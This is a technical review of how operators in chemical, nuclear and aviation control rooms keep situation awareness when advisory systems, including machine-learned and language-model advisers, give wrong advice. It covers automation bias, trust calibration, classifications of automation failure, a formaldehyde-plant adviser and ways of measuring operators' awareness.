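# Operator situation awareness under faulty or manipulated AI advice in safety-critical plants

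## Operators, automated advice and situation awareness

Chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors run mostly under automatic control, supervised by a few operators, a term that covers pilots as well as control-room staff. Operators increasingly use advisory systems, software that diagnoses faults, gives warnings or recommends actions but leaves the decision to them. The advice can be wrong because something broke or because someone tampered with it. Whether operators notice depends heavily on how well they already understand the state of the plant. Specialists in human factors, the study of people working with machines, call this understanding situation awareness.

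In a hypothetical case, two operators are on the night shift at a chemical plant. In one reactor, two liquids combine and give off heat, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. A strainer in the water line has been clogging for hours, and the reactor temperature starts to climb. An alarm sounds. The advisory system's diagnosis is that the temperature sensor has drifted and reads too high. It recommends keeping the feed rate steady and calling an instrument technician. The diagnosis is wrong because the reactor is in fact heating up, and a steady feed keeps the reaction going.

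The crew cannot see any of this directly. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and the control system uses the readings to move valves and pumps and hold each quantity on target. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes how this control is layered in a modern chemical plant. Model predictive control sits above the basic control loops and coordinates them using a mathematical model of the process. Above that, an optimizer steers the whole plant toward economic goals. The upper layers keep the plant within its limits only while the process model remains valid. Displays show the crew the readings, alarms flag those that have crossed a limit, and written procedures set out the response to foreseen events. The advisory system sits beside all this. A safety system, separate from normal control, would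 cut the feed automatically in the example if the temperature reached a fixed limit. Industry standards cover both of the last lines of defence, with ANSI/ISA-18.2 for managing alarms and IEC 61511 for safety systems in process plants. *OperAItor* (2026), an open-source framework for AI agents that act as plant operators, cites both.

Operators still have to handle abnormal conditions even when a safety system can stop the reactor, mostly because stopping is expensive and brings its own hazards. A shutdown forfeits production and puts the plant through a stop and a restart, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. The operator's workload rises during transients, when a plant or aircraft has left steady operation and its condition is changing quickly. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes this work in process plants as monitoring, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and carrying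 out control actions. During an alarm flood, when many alarms go off in quick succession, operators have to do all of it using noisy and incomplete evidence, which they must match to the plant's layout and operating mode (*From Detection to Action*, 2026).

### From controlling to supervising

An operator who controls by hand moves a valve, watches the effect and adjusts. A supervising operator checks that the automation is working and takes over when it is not. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement gives people a job that only someone in direct control could do well. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest, which tends to be the abnormal conditions, to the operator. She wrote about conventional automation in process plants, with some examples from cockpits, and based her argument on other people's studies rather than an experiment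 of her own.

Bainbridge argued that physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may take over manual control as a novice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has lost this skill will struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge of the process decays too, because people easily recall what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that the next generation would not have those skills.

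Operators also rely on shorter-lived knowledge of what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly has not had time to do this.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about thirty minutes when little happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, which leaves open who will notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. In the reactor example, the controller opens the water valve wider for hours as the strainer clogs, so the crew sees a steady temperature until the valve can open no further.

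Bainbridge argued that if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can verify in real time that it is deciding correctly. An operator can at most judge whether the result seems acceptable, and she called this an impossible task. She also held that operators following advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. In one study she cited, operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

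The same paper also reports some evidence in favour of automation. In a cockpit simulator, performance under a heavy workload was better with an autopilot than without, though manual control was better when there was only a single loop to manage. Pilots dealing with an emergency in actual flight reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on. Automation therefore reduces practice but frees attention, and the balance seems to depend on how busy the operator is. Some supervising operators also keep their understanding of the process, because frequent alarms give them plenty of experience in thinking about it. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

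Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the argument from automation to training, procedures and design. A procedure reflects how someone expected the work to go, and in unusual situations departing from it can be safer than complying. They conclude that the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a defect, is what lets people handle events that differ from the plan. Theirs is a position paper about conventional systems, but the point also applies to on-screen recommendations, because an operator who has learned always to follow them is no protection against a bad one.

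### Three levels of situation awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, who divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

In the reactor example, perception means noticing that the reactor temperature is above target and rising, that the cooling-water valve is fully open, and that the water leaving the jacket is warmer than usual.

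Comprehension means seeing that these readings contradict the advice. If the sensor had drifted high, the controller would have opened the valve in response to a false indication (a displayed value that does not match the real condition), extra water would have gone through the jacket, and the water would have come out cooler. It is coming out warmer, so less water must be flowing and each litre is picking up more heat. The reactor is therefore losing its cooling, and the sensor is reading correctly.

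Projection means working out what will happen next. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, which releases heat faster still. If the crew holds the feed steady, the temperature will climb at an increasing rate until the safety system trips. Cutting the feed now may let the crew keep the plant running at low load while someone clears the strainer.

The advice can undermine the crew's situation awareness at any of these levels. After receiving a plausible diagnosis, the operators may never check the water temperature. They may check it but fail to see that it contradicts the diagnosis. Or they may understand that cooling is failing but misjudge how many minutes they have. These failures call for different remedies, which is the main practical reason for distinguishing the levels.

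*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three levels to nuclear control rooms, where operators follow hundreds of interacting parameters along with alarms and procedures under tight time limits. According to the paper, poor awareness shows up as late diagnosis, the wrong choice of procedure or bad team coordination.

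### The circularity objection

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that investigators explain nothing when they attribute an accident to the crew's loss of situation awareness, as they often do. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarize the objection as one of circular reasoning, in which investigators attribute the error to a lack of awareness and then treat the error as evidence of that lack. Dekker later added that the phrase encourages investigators to blame individuals and overlook deficiencies in the system around them.

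Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, made an earlier and more measured version of this argument by separating two uses of the term "situation awareness". He considered the term valuable as a description of a phenomenon, because it directs research toward how a system's design affects performance. When it is used to name a cause inside the operator's head, it becomes, in his words, a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer".

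Endsley rejects the criticism. Her article *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* attributes criticisms of her model to misreadings of it, and in her exchange with Dekker she argued that the concept is distinct, rests on theory, helps designers find what to improve, and does not imply that the operator is at fault. Independent measurement, rather than these arguments, removes the circularity. If researchers pause a simulator and ask the crew for the cooling-water temperature before anything has gone wrong, they learn what the crew knows without reasoning backward from the outcome. They can then see when awareness and outcome differ, since a crew may understand everything and run out of time, or understand little and be lucky.

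A third position accepts much of Dekker's complaint but keeps the concept of situation awareness. In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton argue that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, and that systems rather than individuals lose it. On that view, the reactor crew's ignorance of the clogged strainer was partly a failure of the plant, which had no flow reading on the cooling line.

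Flach's objection seems right about accident reports but much weaker against experiments that measure awareness separately. Work that combines the two needs careful reading. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat awareness as a hidden state between working conditions, such as training and stress, and the probability of human error. They built the causal part of their model from 212 reports of operating events between 2007 and 2021. Events are reported because something went wrong, which is the situation Flach warned about. Their simulator trials of a steam generator tube rupture partly answer the objection, but in those trials the model predicted operators' ratings of their own awareness. When assessing a workplace, it is safer to record which reading nobody saw or understood, and why, than to list "lost situation awareness" as a cause.

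### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

In *Automation bias*, a study of airline cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no prompt. A commission error is acting on advice that is wrong. In the reactor example, a crew that held the feed as recommended would be making a commission error. If the advisory system had given no prompt and the crew had therefore missed the rising temperature, that would be an omission error.

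In an experiment reported to NASA in *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka counted both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported map positions. Half of them had a monitoring aid that prompted them, and she told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. On six events where the aid stayed silent, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without the aid. On six others, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. The aided group still did better over all hundred events, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The participants were undergraduates using a desktop simulation and a simple prompter, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would err. They do show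 that an aid that is usually right can raise the average score while causing new errors.

Complacency, a related idea, means checking automation too little because one assumes that it is working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The review explains both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. This explanation fits the control room better than laziness does, because a crew in an alarm flood has good reason to attend to whatever nobody else is handling.

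Trust differs from these behaviours. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, and it depends on more than trust. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to use it. In Skitka's experiment, the aid was right 94% of the time and the students estimated its accuracy at about 82%, yet they still followed its wrong instructions.

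Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability, while distrust falls short of it and leads people to reject good help. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution, which is how finely it tracks differences in capability, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If a reactor's advisory system is excellent at spotting pump failures but poor at telling sensor drift from lost cooling, an operator with a single overall opinion of it, however accurate on average, will trust it too much when a clogged strainer cuts cooling. For the same reason, reliance needs to be measured separately for right and wrong advice. If the advice is right 95% of the time, an operator who accepts all of it is also right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

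### Three kinds of advisory system

Nearly all the findings so far concern conventional automation, and advisory systems now differ a good deal in how they produce advice.

Rule-based warnings follow conditions that engineers wrote down, such as a temperature passing a limit. An operator can learn the rule and check it against the gauge. Statistical or learned diagnosis typically uses data to model how measurements move together in normal running, and flags departures from that pattern. The software may then name the most likely fault based on examples in its training records. The operator can see the conclusion but usually has no rule to look up, and the software may mislabel a fault that is absent from its records as one that it was trained on.

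*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language-model assistant on an experimental rig. The software computes total power from voltage and current, takes 45% of that as an electricity figure, and averages the heater temperatures. When an operator types a question, such as whether it is safe to raise reactor power, the software adds these figures to the question and sends both to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes the reply. A false sensor reading would also go into the prompt.

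Research on the newer systems is moving fast, but it is mostly about what the software can do. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam that American reactor operators must pass. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* applies a language model to the abnormal cases that plants now leave to people, and notes that nobody has yet specified the limits of such a model's authority, or the checks on its output, precisely enough to quantify them. A model's high exam score does not show whether an operator would catch its mistakes.

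Error rates measured with one kind of system may not hold for another. Skitka's aid issued short instructions, and her students had gauges they knew to be perfect. A language model also gives reasons for its conclusion. Those reasons might expose a mistake ("the water is leaving cooler than usual" is easy to check) or make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, and we cannot learn which from an experiment with bare prompts. Omission errors also change when an assistant only answers questions. Operators don't expect it to prompt them, so a missing prompt cannot mislead them, but they also get no warning of a problem they didn't think to ask about. Some tools make no single recommendation. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the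 control room of a power transmission operator. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, so operators have little opportunity to make a commission error in the usual sense of accepting the one wrong instruction.

Bainbridge's argument generalises better than the numbers do because it depends on what happens to people who stop practising. An operator who lets software do the diagnosing loses practice whether the software is a hundred fixed rules or a language model.

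## Setting out what an advisory system does and how its advice can be wrong

Anyone assessing a control room should start by writing down what each advisory system in it advises, which data it uses, who receives the advice, and what else uses the same data.

The entries need to be specific because "supports diagnosis" could mean anything from a ranked list of possible faults to an instruction to open a valve. The recipient matters because a maintenance engineer reading the advice the next morning is much more likely to catch a mistake than a shift operator in the middle of a transient. The data matter because a false reading can affect the advice only if the software receives it or someone types it in.

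The entry on shared data is the easiest to leave out. In the reactor example, a single temperature sensor could feed the controller, the display, the high-temperature alarm and the advisory system. If that sensor sticks, all four agree and are wrong. An operator who checks the advice against the display won't find the error, because both rely on the same reading.

### An adviser for a formaldehyde plant

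*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes one advisory system in enough detail to fill in nearly the whole record. The system runs on a simulated plant that makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour by reacting methanol with air. It combines a probability model based on the physics of the process with a machine-learned component.

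The advisory system covers three faults, two of which concern the methanol tank. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid. As the pump draws methanol out, more nitrogen has to flow in, or the pressure drops and the tank can implode. Too much nitrogen can make the tank explode. Normally, an automatic controller keeps the nitrogen flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour. The advice appears in one corner of a support screen, which also shows the alarm list, the written procedures and a production graph. The control room operator decides whether to follow the advice and makes any change by hand.

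Suppose the automatic control fails and the nitrogen flow drops. The adviser first looks for readings that don't belong together, using an influence diagram. This is a network of quantities linked by probabilities, with extra nodes for the operator's options and for the cost of each outcome. For a set of readings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the software computes a measure of conflict:

$$\mathrm{conf}(e_1,\dots,e_n)=\log\frac{P(e_1)\times\dots\times P(e_n)}{P(e_1,\dots,e_n)}$$

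The top of the fraction is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they should occur together according to the model. If the result is above zero, the combination is less likely under the model than it would be by chance, and the software flags a conflict.

Suppose the controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 6% of the time, nearly always because an operator has set it low by hand. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 5.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.06), but in the model they coincide only 1% of the time. The fraction is 0.054 / 0.01, or 5.4. Its logarithm is positive, so the software flags a conflict and then adds a possible fault to the calculation. If the control valve is in a failed state 1% of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.9% of the time, the fraction becomes 0.00054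 / 0.009, or 0.06. The logarithm is now negative, which means the valve fault explains the readings, so the software reports it as the diagnosis.

The diagram then compares the operator's options. For each one, it multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about a million US dollars. To get the probabilities, the model uses the gas law to forecast the tank pressure in ten one-minute steps. It divides quantities into intervals, because fine divisions would make the calculation too slow, so its recommendation is also an interval. In this case, it recommends switching the controller to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour.

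The operator has to enter a single number, and a reinforcement-learning agent proposes one. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, and it loses points for every deviation of the process readings from their targets. Here it proposes 5.6 cubic metres an hour. Because nobody can readily inspect how the agent arrives at its number, the software checks the number against the diagram's range. If the number is outside the range, the software discards it and shows the operator only the range. Since 5.6 is between 4 and 7, the operator sees it, along with the diagnosis and the possible consequences.

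The diagnosis can be wrong even when every sensor works. In another scenario, the main nitrogen source has failed, but the readings at first match those of a failed control valve, so the adviser reports a valve failure. When it re-evaluates ten seconds later, the flow still does not match the setting, and it changes its diagnosis to the nitrogen source. It then recommends switching to the backup supply, which takes two minutes, and reducing the pump power meanwhile so that the pressure falls more slowly. An operator who acts on the first diagnosis and looks away could miss the correction.

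A false reading that reaches both parts of the adviser is a harder problem, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the flow meter sticks at a low value while the real flow is normal. The diagram detects a conflict between automatic mode and low flow, attributes it to the control valve, and recommends manual control at a higher flow. The agent also works from plant readings and may well propose a number inside the range. The operator then adds nitrogen to a tank that already had enough. The pressure display is the best clue, because the pressure would have fallen if nitrogen had really been lost, and it has not.

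A false pressure reading during a real valve failure removes that clue. The diagram starts its ten-minute forecast from the pressure reading, and the agent tries to bring the readings back to their targets. If the sensor reads too low, both will tend to err towards too much nitrogen, so the agent's number can fall inside a range that is itself wrong. The range check protects the operator from bad advice from the agent when the diagram is right, but offers little protection from an error that the two share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. The alarm list probably uses the same sensor, so it might appear to confirm the advice.

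The assessor's record for this system should therefore list each reading with an independent way to check it. For the tank pressure, that might be a gauge on the tank itself or a rough calculation from the liquid level and the amount of nitrogen supplied.

The record should also state what the adviser does not cover. Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged it infeasible to model the whole process, so for the third fault, in the heat recovery section, they modelled only the parts relevant to it. When the software finds no anomaly, it recommends monitoring the plant. An operator could easily take this to mean that the whole plant is normal, although the models cover only parts of it.

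The published description also mislabels two values in the paper's pressure equation. The text gives the temperature, 298, in degrees Celsius and describes the molar mass, 28, as that of methanol. The equation is correct, but 298 is in kelvin and 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. An engineer who later changed the numbers to match the labels would put an error into every forecast.

### Systems in use in late 2026

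The formaldehyde adviser is a research system that its developers tested mostly on students, in an experiment described later. Public information about commercial systems comes largely from the companies that sell them, and it is not enough to complete many of the assessor's entries.

Honeywell, which makes control systems for process plants, launched its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026 after pilots with the energy companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. According to *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026), the assistant connects to Honeywell's plant control system, uses past and live data to forecast equipment failures and unsafe conditions, and uses large language models to advise control room staff. Honeywell says that in the pilots the assistant predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes before they occurred. That could be very useful to an operator,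 but the figure does not show how many alarms the assistant missed, or how often it predicted one that never came. Operators learn to ignore a system that warns too often, so an assessor should ask for both numbers. Because the advice depends on the control system's data, a false reading there could affect both the display and the forecast.

AspenTech, a supplier of process software, sells an adviser called AVA that works with its advanced process control, which uses a model to coordinate a plant's basic control loops. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Heiko Claussen, the company's chief technologist for AI, says that a language model asked to explain a controller would make something up. AVA runs simulations instead. Asked why a crude oil unit is below its target of 25,000 barrels a day, it takes a snapshot of the controller's current state, simulates changes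 to one variable after another, and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. An engineer can trace each option back to the simulation that produced it. This addresses invented explanations but not a false reading in the snapshot, because every simulation would start from that reading.

Dow, the chemical company, tested AVA on a couple of its controllers with mixed results. Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist there, said that Dow's experts had questioned it and learned little beyond what their existing monitoring tools already showed. Dow had not released it to operators or less experienced support staff because it cost too much for the value it provided. Ashcraft also said that operators abandon advisers that cannot explain their conclusions, and are right to, because an operator who sees something inexplicable "is obligated to turn it off". This is one engineer's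 experience, not a measurement, but it points to a different failure from automation bias, in which operators stop using an adviser and lose its help when it is right.

Ashcraft expected newer staff to gain the most from such tools, because experienced engineers often reach the same conclusions faster on their own. This is a little worrying, since newer staff are also the least likely to notice a mistake. He was concerned that an operator might follow a recommendation without finding out why the plant had changed. A blocked heat exchanger, a plugging instrument and a change in feed quality can all reduce output, and an adjustment that is harmless for one of these causes could be harmful for another.

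Conventional automation already produces this problem. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer quoted in the same article, watched operators deal with equipment failures on the same type of unit. One noticed a broken belt on a cooling fan and realised that the automatic control would cut the feed in response to the rising temperature. He adjusted the control model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. Another operator saw the feed cut and could say only that the controller had done it.

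The label "AI" does little to help an assessor fill in the record. Mark Luciw of the consultancy ARC Advisory Group told Chemical Processing that much of what vendors now market as AI is predictive analytics and old algorithms under new terminology. The assessor needs to know whether a product applies fixed rules, compares readings with past patterns, simulates the process or generates text, because each method goes wrong differently.

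In August 2026, Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which works from documents, available to nuclear plants across North America. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and another searches records of past events at other plants. A third part, for troubleshooting, was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year. Atomic Canyon (2026) says NIVA cites its source records, so users can check the answers.

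NIVA has no link to plant systems, so a stuck sensor cannot feed it a false value directly, but an operator can include that value in a question. If a faulty sensor shows a high temperature in a pump bearing and the operator asks what to do about it, NIVA may give an accurate, correctly cited answer about a problem the pump does not have.

Other nuclear products do read plant data. Nuclearn (2026), another supplier, launched a tool called Equipment AI in July that combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to diagnose equipment problems and sort out alarms. The company says the tool is already live at several nuclear plants. It describes the users mainly as engineers, who normally have longer to think than the control room crew. The users may change, because in August Nuclearn announced a collaboration with the simulator company GSE Solutions that is to include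 AI-assisted decision support for operators. An assessor who had recorded the users as engineers would then have to revise the entry, even if the software stayed much the same.

### The Korean operator support system

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has been developing a support system for reactor operators since 2022, which is meant to start helping them earlier than an alarm can. Koo (2023) points out in *Development of Nuclear Transient Early Warning System* that operators who respond to alarms start late, because an alarm appears only after a reading has passed its set limit.

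*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) describes a support system built as a chain of modules. A neural network first checks whether the incoming signals resemble the data it was trained on. If they do, they go straight to the other modules. If they don't, the software examines them further and replaces any signal it finds faulty with a reconstruction.

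The next module diagnoses the plant's condition. It has to learn largely from simulators, which never behave quite like a real plant, so KAERI is testing a training method meant to make the diagnosis depend less on where the data came from. A prediction module then uses the readings and the diagnosis to forecast how the plant will behave, and from that forecast estimates how long remains before the reactor shuts down automatically. The last module suggests actions. It has learned how to respond to single faults from the plant's written procedures. For several faults at once, where no standard procedure exists, it uses reinforcement learning to try to restore the plant's essential functions.

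The signal check addresses the weakness in the formaldehyde adviser, both parts of which use the readings unchecked. It probably works best on readings that look strange. A sensor stuck at an ordinary value may resemble the training data closely enough to pass. A real but very unusual condition will also look unfamiliar, so the software might replace a true reading with a normal one. Tests on the finished system would be needed to show how often either error happens.

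An error in one output can also cause errors in later ones, because the forecast depends on the diagnosis and the estimate of the remaining time depends on the forecast. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator may see a wrong fault, a wrong forecast and a wrong number of minutes that are all consistent with one another. The operator could easily take that consistency as confirmation, although all three errors come from the same mistake.

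Advisory systems are still being developed. Jang and Koo (2025), in *Functional Requirements of an Intelligent Decision Support System Prototype in Korean NPPs*, set out what a prototype for the main control room has to do in normal and abnormal conditions. KAERI plans to evaluate its system on a simulator of Korean reactors. Lee (2026), in *Human System Interface Design Considerations for Adding an Operator Support System*, discusses adding such a system to an existing digital control room and notes that nuclear facilities commonly modify and add to their systems during operation. The assessor's record will therefore go out of date unless someone revises it with every change.

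### Elementary and systemic failures

When a stuck flow meter causes the formaldehyde adviser to give wrong advice, no part of the advisory software has broken. In a 2023 article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, the human factors researchers Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson proposed a way to classify such cases. They wrote about conventional automation in aircraft and nuclear plants, but their classification also fits advisory systems that learn from data.

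Skraaning (2024) summarises the scheme in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*. In an elementary automation failure, a programming error, broken hardware, faulty control logic or a loss of power in the automation itself makes its output missing, inaccurate or spurious. In a systemic automation failure, each part may work as designed, and the trouble arises from how the parts combine. A faulty sensor may feed the automation, two automatic systems may work against each other, or the automation may be running in conditions it was not designed for. Automation can also mask a failing component, as the controller did with the clogged strainer in the reactor example.

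A supplier that checks its software against the specification will find many elementary failures but hardly any systemic ones, because systemic failures involve the plant's own sensors, its other software and the conditions at the time. Finding them requires tests with the system connected to the plant or to a good simulator of it.

Skraaning's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed on 29 October 2018, twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, and killed all 189 people on board. Another crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Both aircraft had a function called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor reading was false, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots, who were also dealing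 with false warnings from the same bad data, tried to pull it up.

The accidents show how a faulty shared sensor can affect automation, but they are not evidence about how operators treat recommendations, because MCAS acted on its own and gave no advice. The House Transportation Committee of the US Congress found that the failure of one sensor was enough to make MCAS act wrongly, that Boeing had removed references to MCAS and left pilots uninformed about it, and that an alert meant to show a disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors did not work.

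According to Skraaning, the automation "worked flawlessly" as designed and became uncontrollable because its input was unreliable. The House committee partly disagrees, because it found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. The classification therefore depends on whether one compares the system with Boeing's intentions or with its written requirements, which evidently differed. The disagreement gives an assessor reason to obtain the requirements and to treat a supplier's assurance that a system "performed as designed" with some caution.

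Other researchers emphasise what the pilots could see. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, by Skraaning, Jamieson and a third researcher, treats the accidents as a catastrophic failure of transparency, meaning that the crew could not tell what the automation was doing. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) goes further and argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, whether the automation has failed or is performing as designed. That seems right as a goal for designers, but it would not have been enough for the formaldehyde tank, where the adviser's reasoning would still have started from a false flow reading, however clearly it was displayed.

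The taxonomy has two further headings, one for breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation and one for slips and misconceptions by people and organisations. Critics object that this arrangement mixes causes with effects. For example, the list includes both a faulty sensor and "Automation provides misleading support to operators", which the sensor might cause, so a single event can appear in two places.

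Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, raises a related objection about blame. The scheme lists operators' unfamiliarity with the automation, due to inadequate training, among the human and organisational slips, but Chiou points out that a poor interface may have kept them from learning. The phrase "automation failure" has the opposite bias, because it leads investigators to focus on the technology and overlook the organisation that never tested for the situation. She would keep the list as a tool for finding hazards during testing, but replace its separate columns with labels that can overlap, so that the people responsible for the software, the training and the interface have to work together.

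Skraaning was still using the four columns in October 2024, nine months after Chiou's article. His heading for them, "automation-induced human performance challenges", partly answers the criticism. If the purpose is to list whatever makes the operator's task harder, the list can include both causes and symptoms. He also used the scheme in simulator experiments at Halden in Norway that examine how individual reactor operators cope with systemic failures. That is a good defence of the list as a source of test scenarios, but an accident investigator, who has to establish what led to what, still needs causes and effects kept apart.

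### Six ways advice can fail

An assessor can avoid the problem by recording the cause and the effect separately. The cause might be a stuck sensor, a programming error, an outdated procedure or deliberate manipulation (covered in a later section). The effect is the flaw in the advice the operator receives, which takes one of six forms.

| Flaw in the advice | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
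| Wrong | The adviser blames the control valve when the nitrogen source has failed. | Which independent reading would contradict the advice, and can the operator see it? |
| Missing | The adviser recommends monitoring while a fault develops outside its models. | Which faults does the system not cover, and do operators know? |
| Late | A correct diagnosis arrives when there is no longer time to switch to the backup supply. | How long does the recommended action take, and how long does the operator have? |
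| Over-confident | The system shows 95% certainty for a kind of fault that it diagnoses correctly 70% of the time. | How often have diagnoses at each stated level of certainty been right? |
| Right for a different plant state | Advice to reduce the pump power stays on the screen after the pressure has recovered. | Which operating conditions does the advice assume, and does it disappear when they change? |
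| True but misleading | Every option in a ranked list would raise production, and none of them mentions the blocked heat exchanger. | What would an experienced operator want to know that the advice leaves out? |

One piece of advice can have several of these flaws. A wrong diagnosis shown with high certainty is worse than the same diagnosis shown with a warning. Chae and colleagues single out the first case as a way their system could lead operators into error.

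Unlike the other errors, over-confidence cannot be detected from a single case. A diagnosis shown as 95% certain can be correct even if 95% is far too high. To detect over-confidence, the assessor has to count how many diagnoses at each confidence level were right, over a long series of cases that includes unusual ones. If the supplier tested its system only on faults from the training records, this count will make the system's confidence look more accurate than it is.

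Advice that is wrong for the plant's current state was often right earlier. In the formaldehyde plant, reducing the pump power is right for the two minutes that the backup supply takes to start, and the adviser later recommends returning the pump to automatic. An operator who is busy with another alarm may carry out the first instruction after it has stopped applying. A system trained on full-power operation has the same flaw when it advises a crew at low power, and the flaw is harder to spot there because the advice never changes. Showing the time and the assumed conditions beside each recommendation would help with both problems.

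Misleading advice is hardest to test for when every statement in it is true, because it will pass an accuracy check. The flaw is that it omits information the operator needs. A practical test is to give experienced operators the same plant data without the advice, ask what they would want to find out before acting, and compare their questions with what the system displays.

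## Measuring what operators know and how far they rely on advice

After recording how the advice can go wrong, an assessor needs to find out whether the crew would notice. That depends on what the operators know about the plant at that moment and on how readily they follow the advice, and each needs its own measurement. Researchers developed the measures of awareness for conventional displays and automation, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from those settings. The main exception is a set of trials with the formaldehyde adviser, which is partly machine-learned.

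Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 measurement tools. Researchers had used 26 of them on healthcare staff, so only a small part of this evidence comes from control rooms. Three of the tools appear repeatedly in control room research, and they differ mainly in when researchers question the operator.

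### Freezing the simulator

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, needs a simulator. While the crew works through a scenario, the assessor stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. Each operator answers questions from memory, and then the simulation resumes. The assessor later compares the answers with the simulator's record of the plant at the time of the stop or, for questions of judgement, with the answers of experts who had full information.

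Chen and colleagues published the questions they asked 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, during a simulated steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam circuit. The table lists three of these questions beside ones that would suit the reactor with the clogged strainer.

| Level | Reactor with the clogged strainer | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Is the water leaving the jacket warmer than an hour ago, cooler, or the same? | Is the pressure in the failed steam generator rising, falling or stable? |
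| Comprehension | Has the sensor drifted, or is the reactor losing its cooling? | What type of accident may have occurred? |
| Projection | If the feed stays steady, will the reactor trip within ten minutes? | Will the reactor enter a shutdown condition? |

Nearly all of the 18 questions in their first round are about present values, trends and equipment. None of the 28 questions in the second round is about what will happen next, so a crew could answer them all correctly without knowing how many minutes it had left. It is easy to end up with such a list because questions about the present are the simplest to write and mark.

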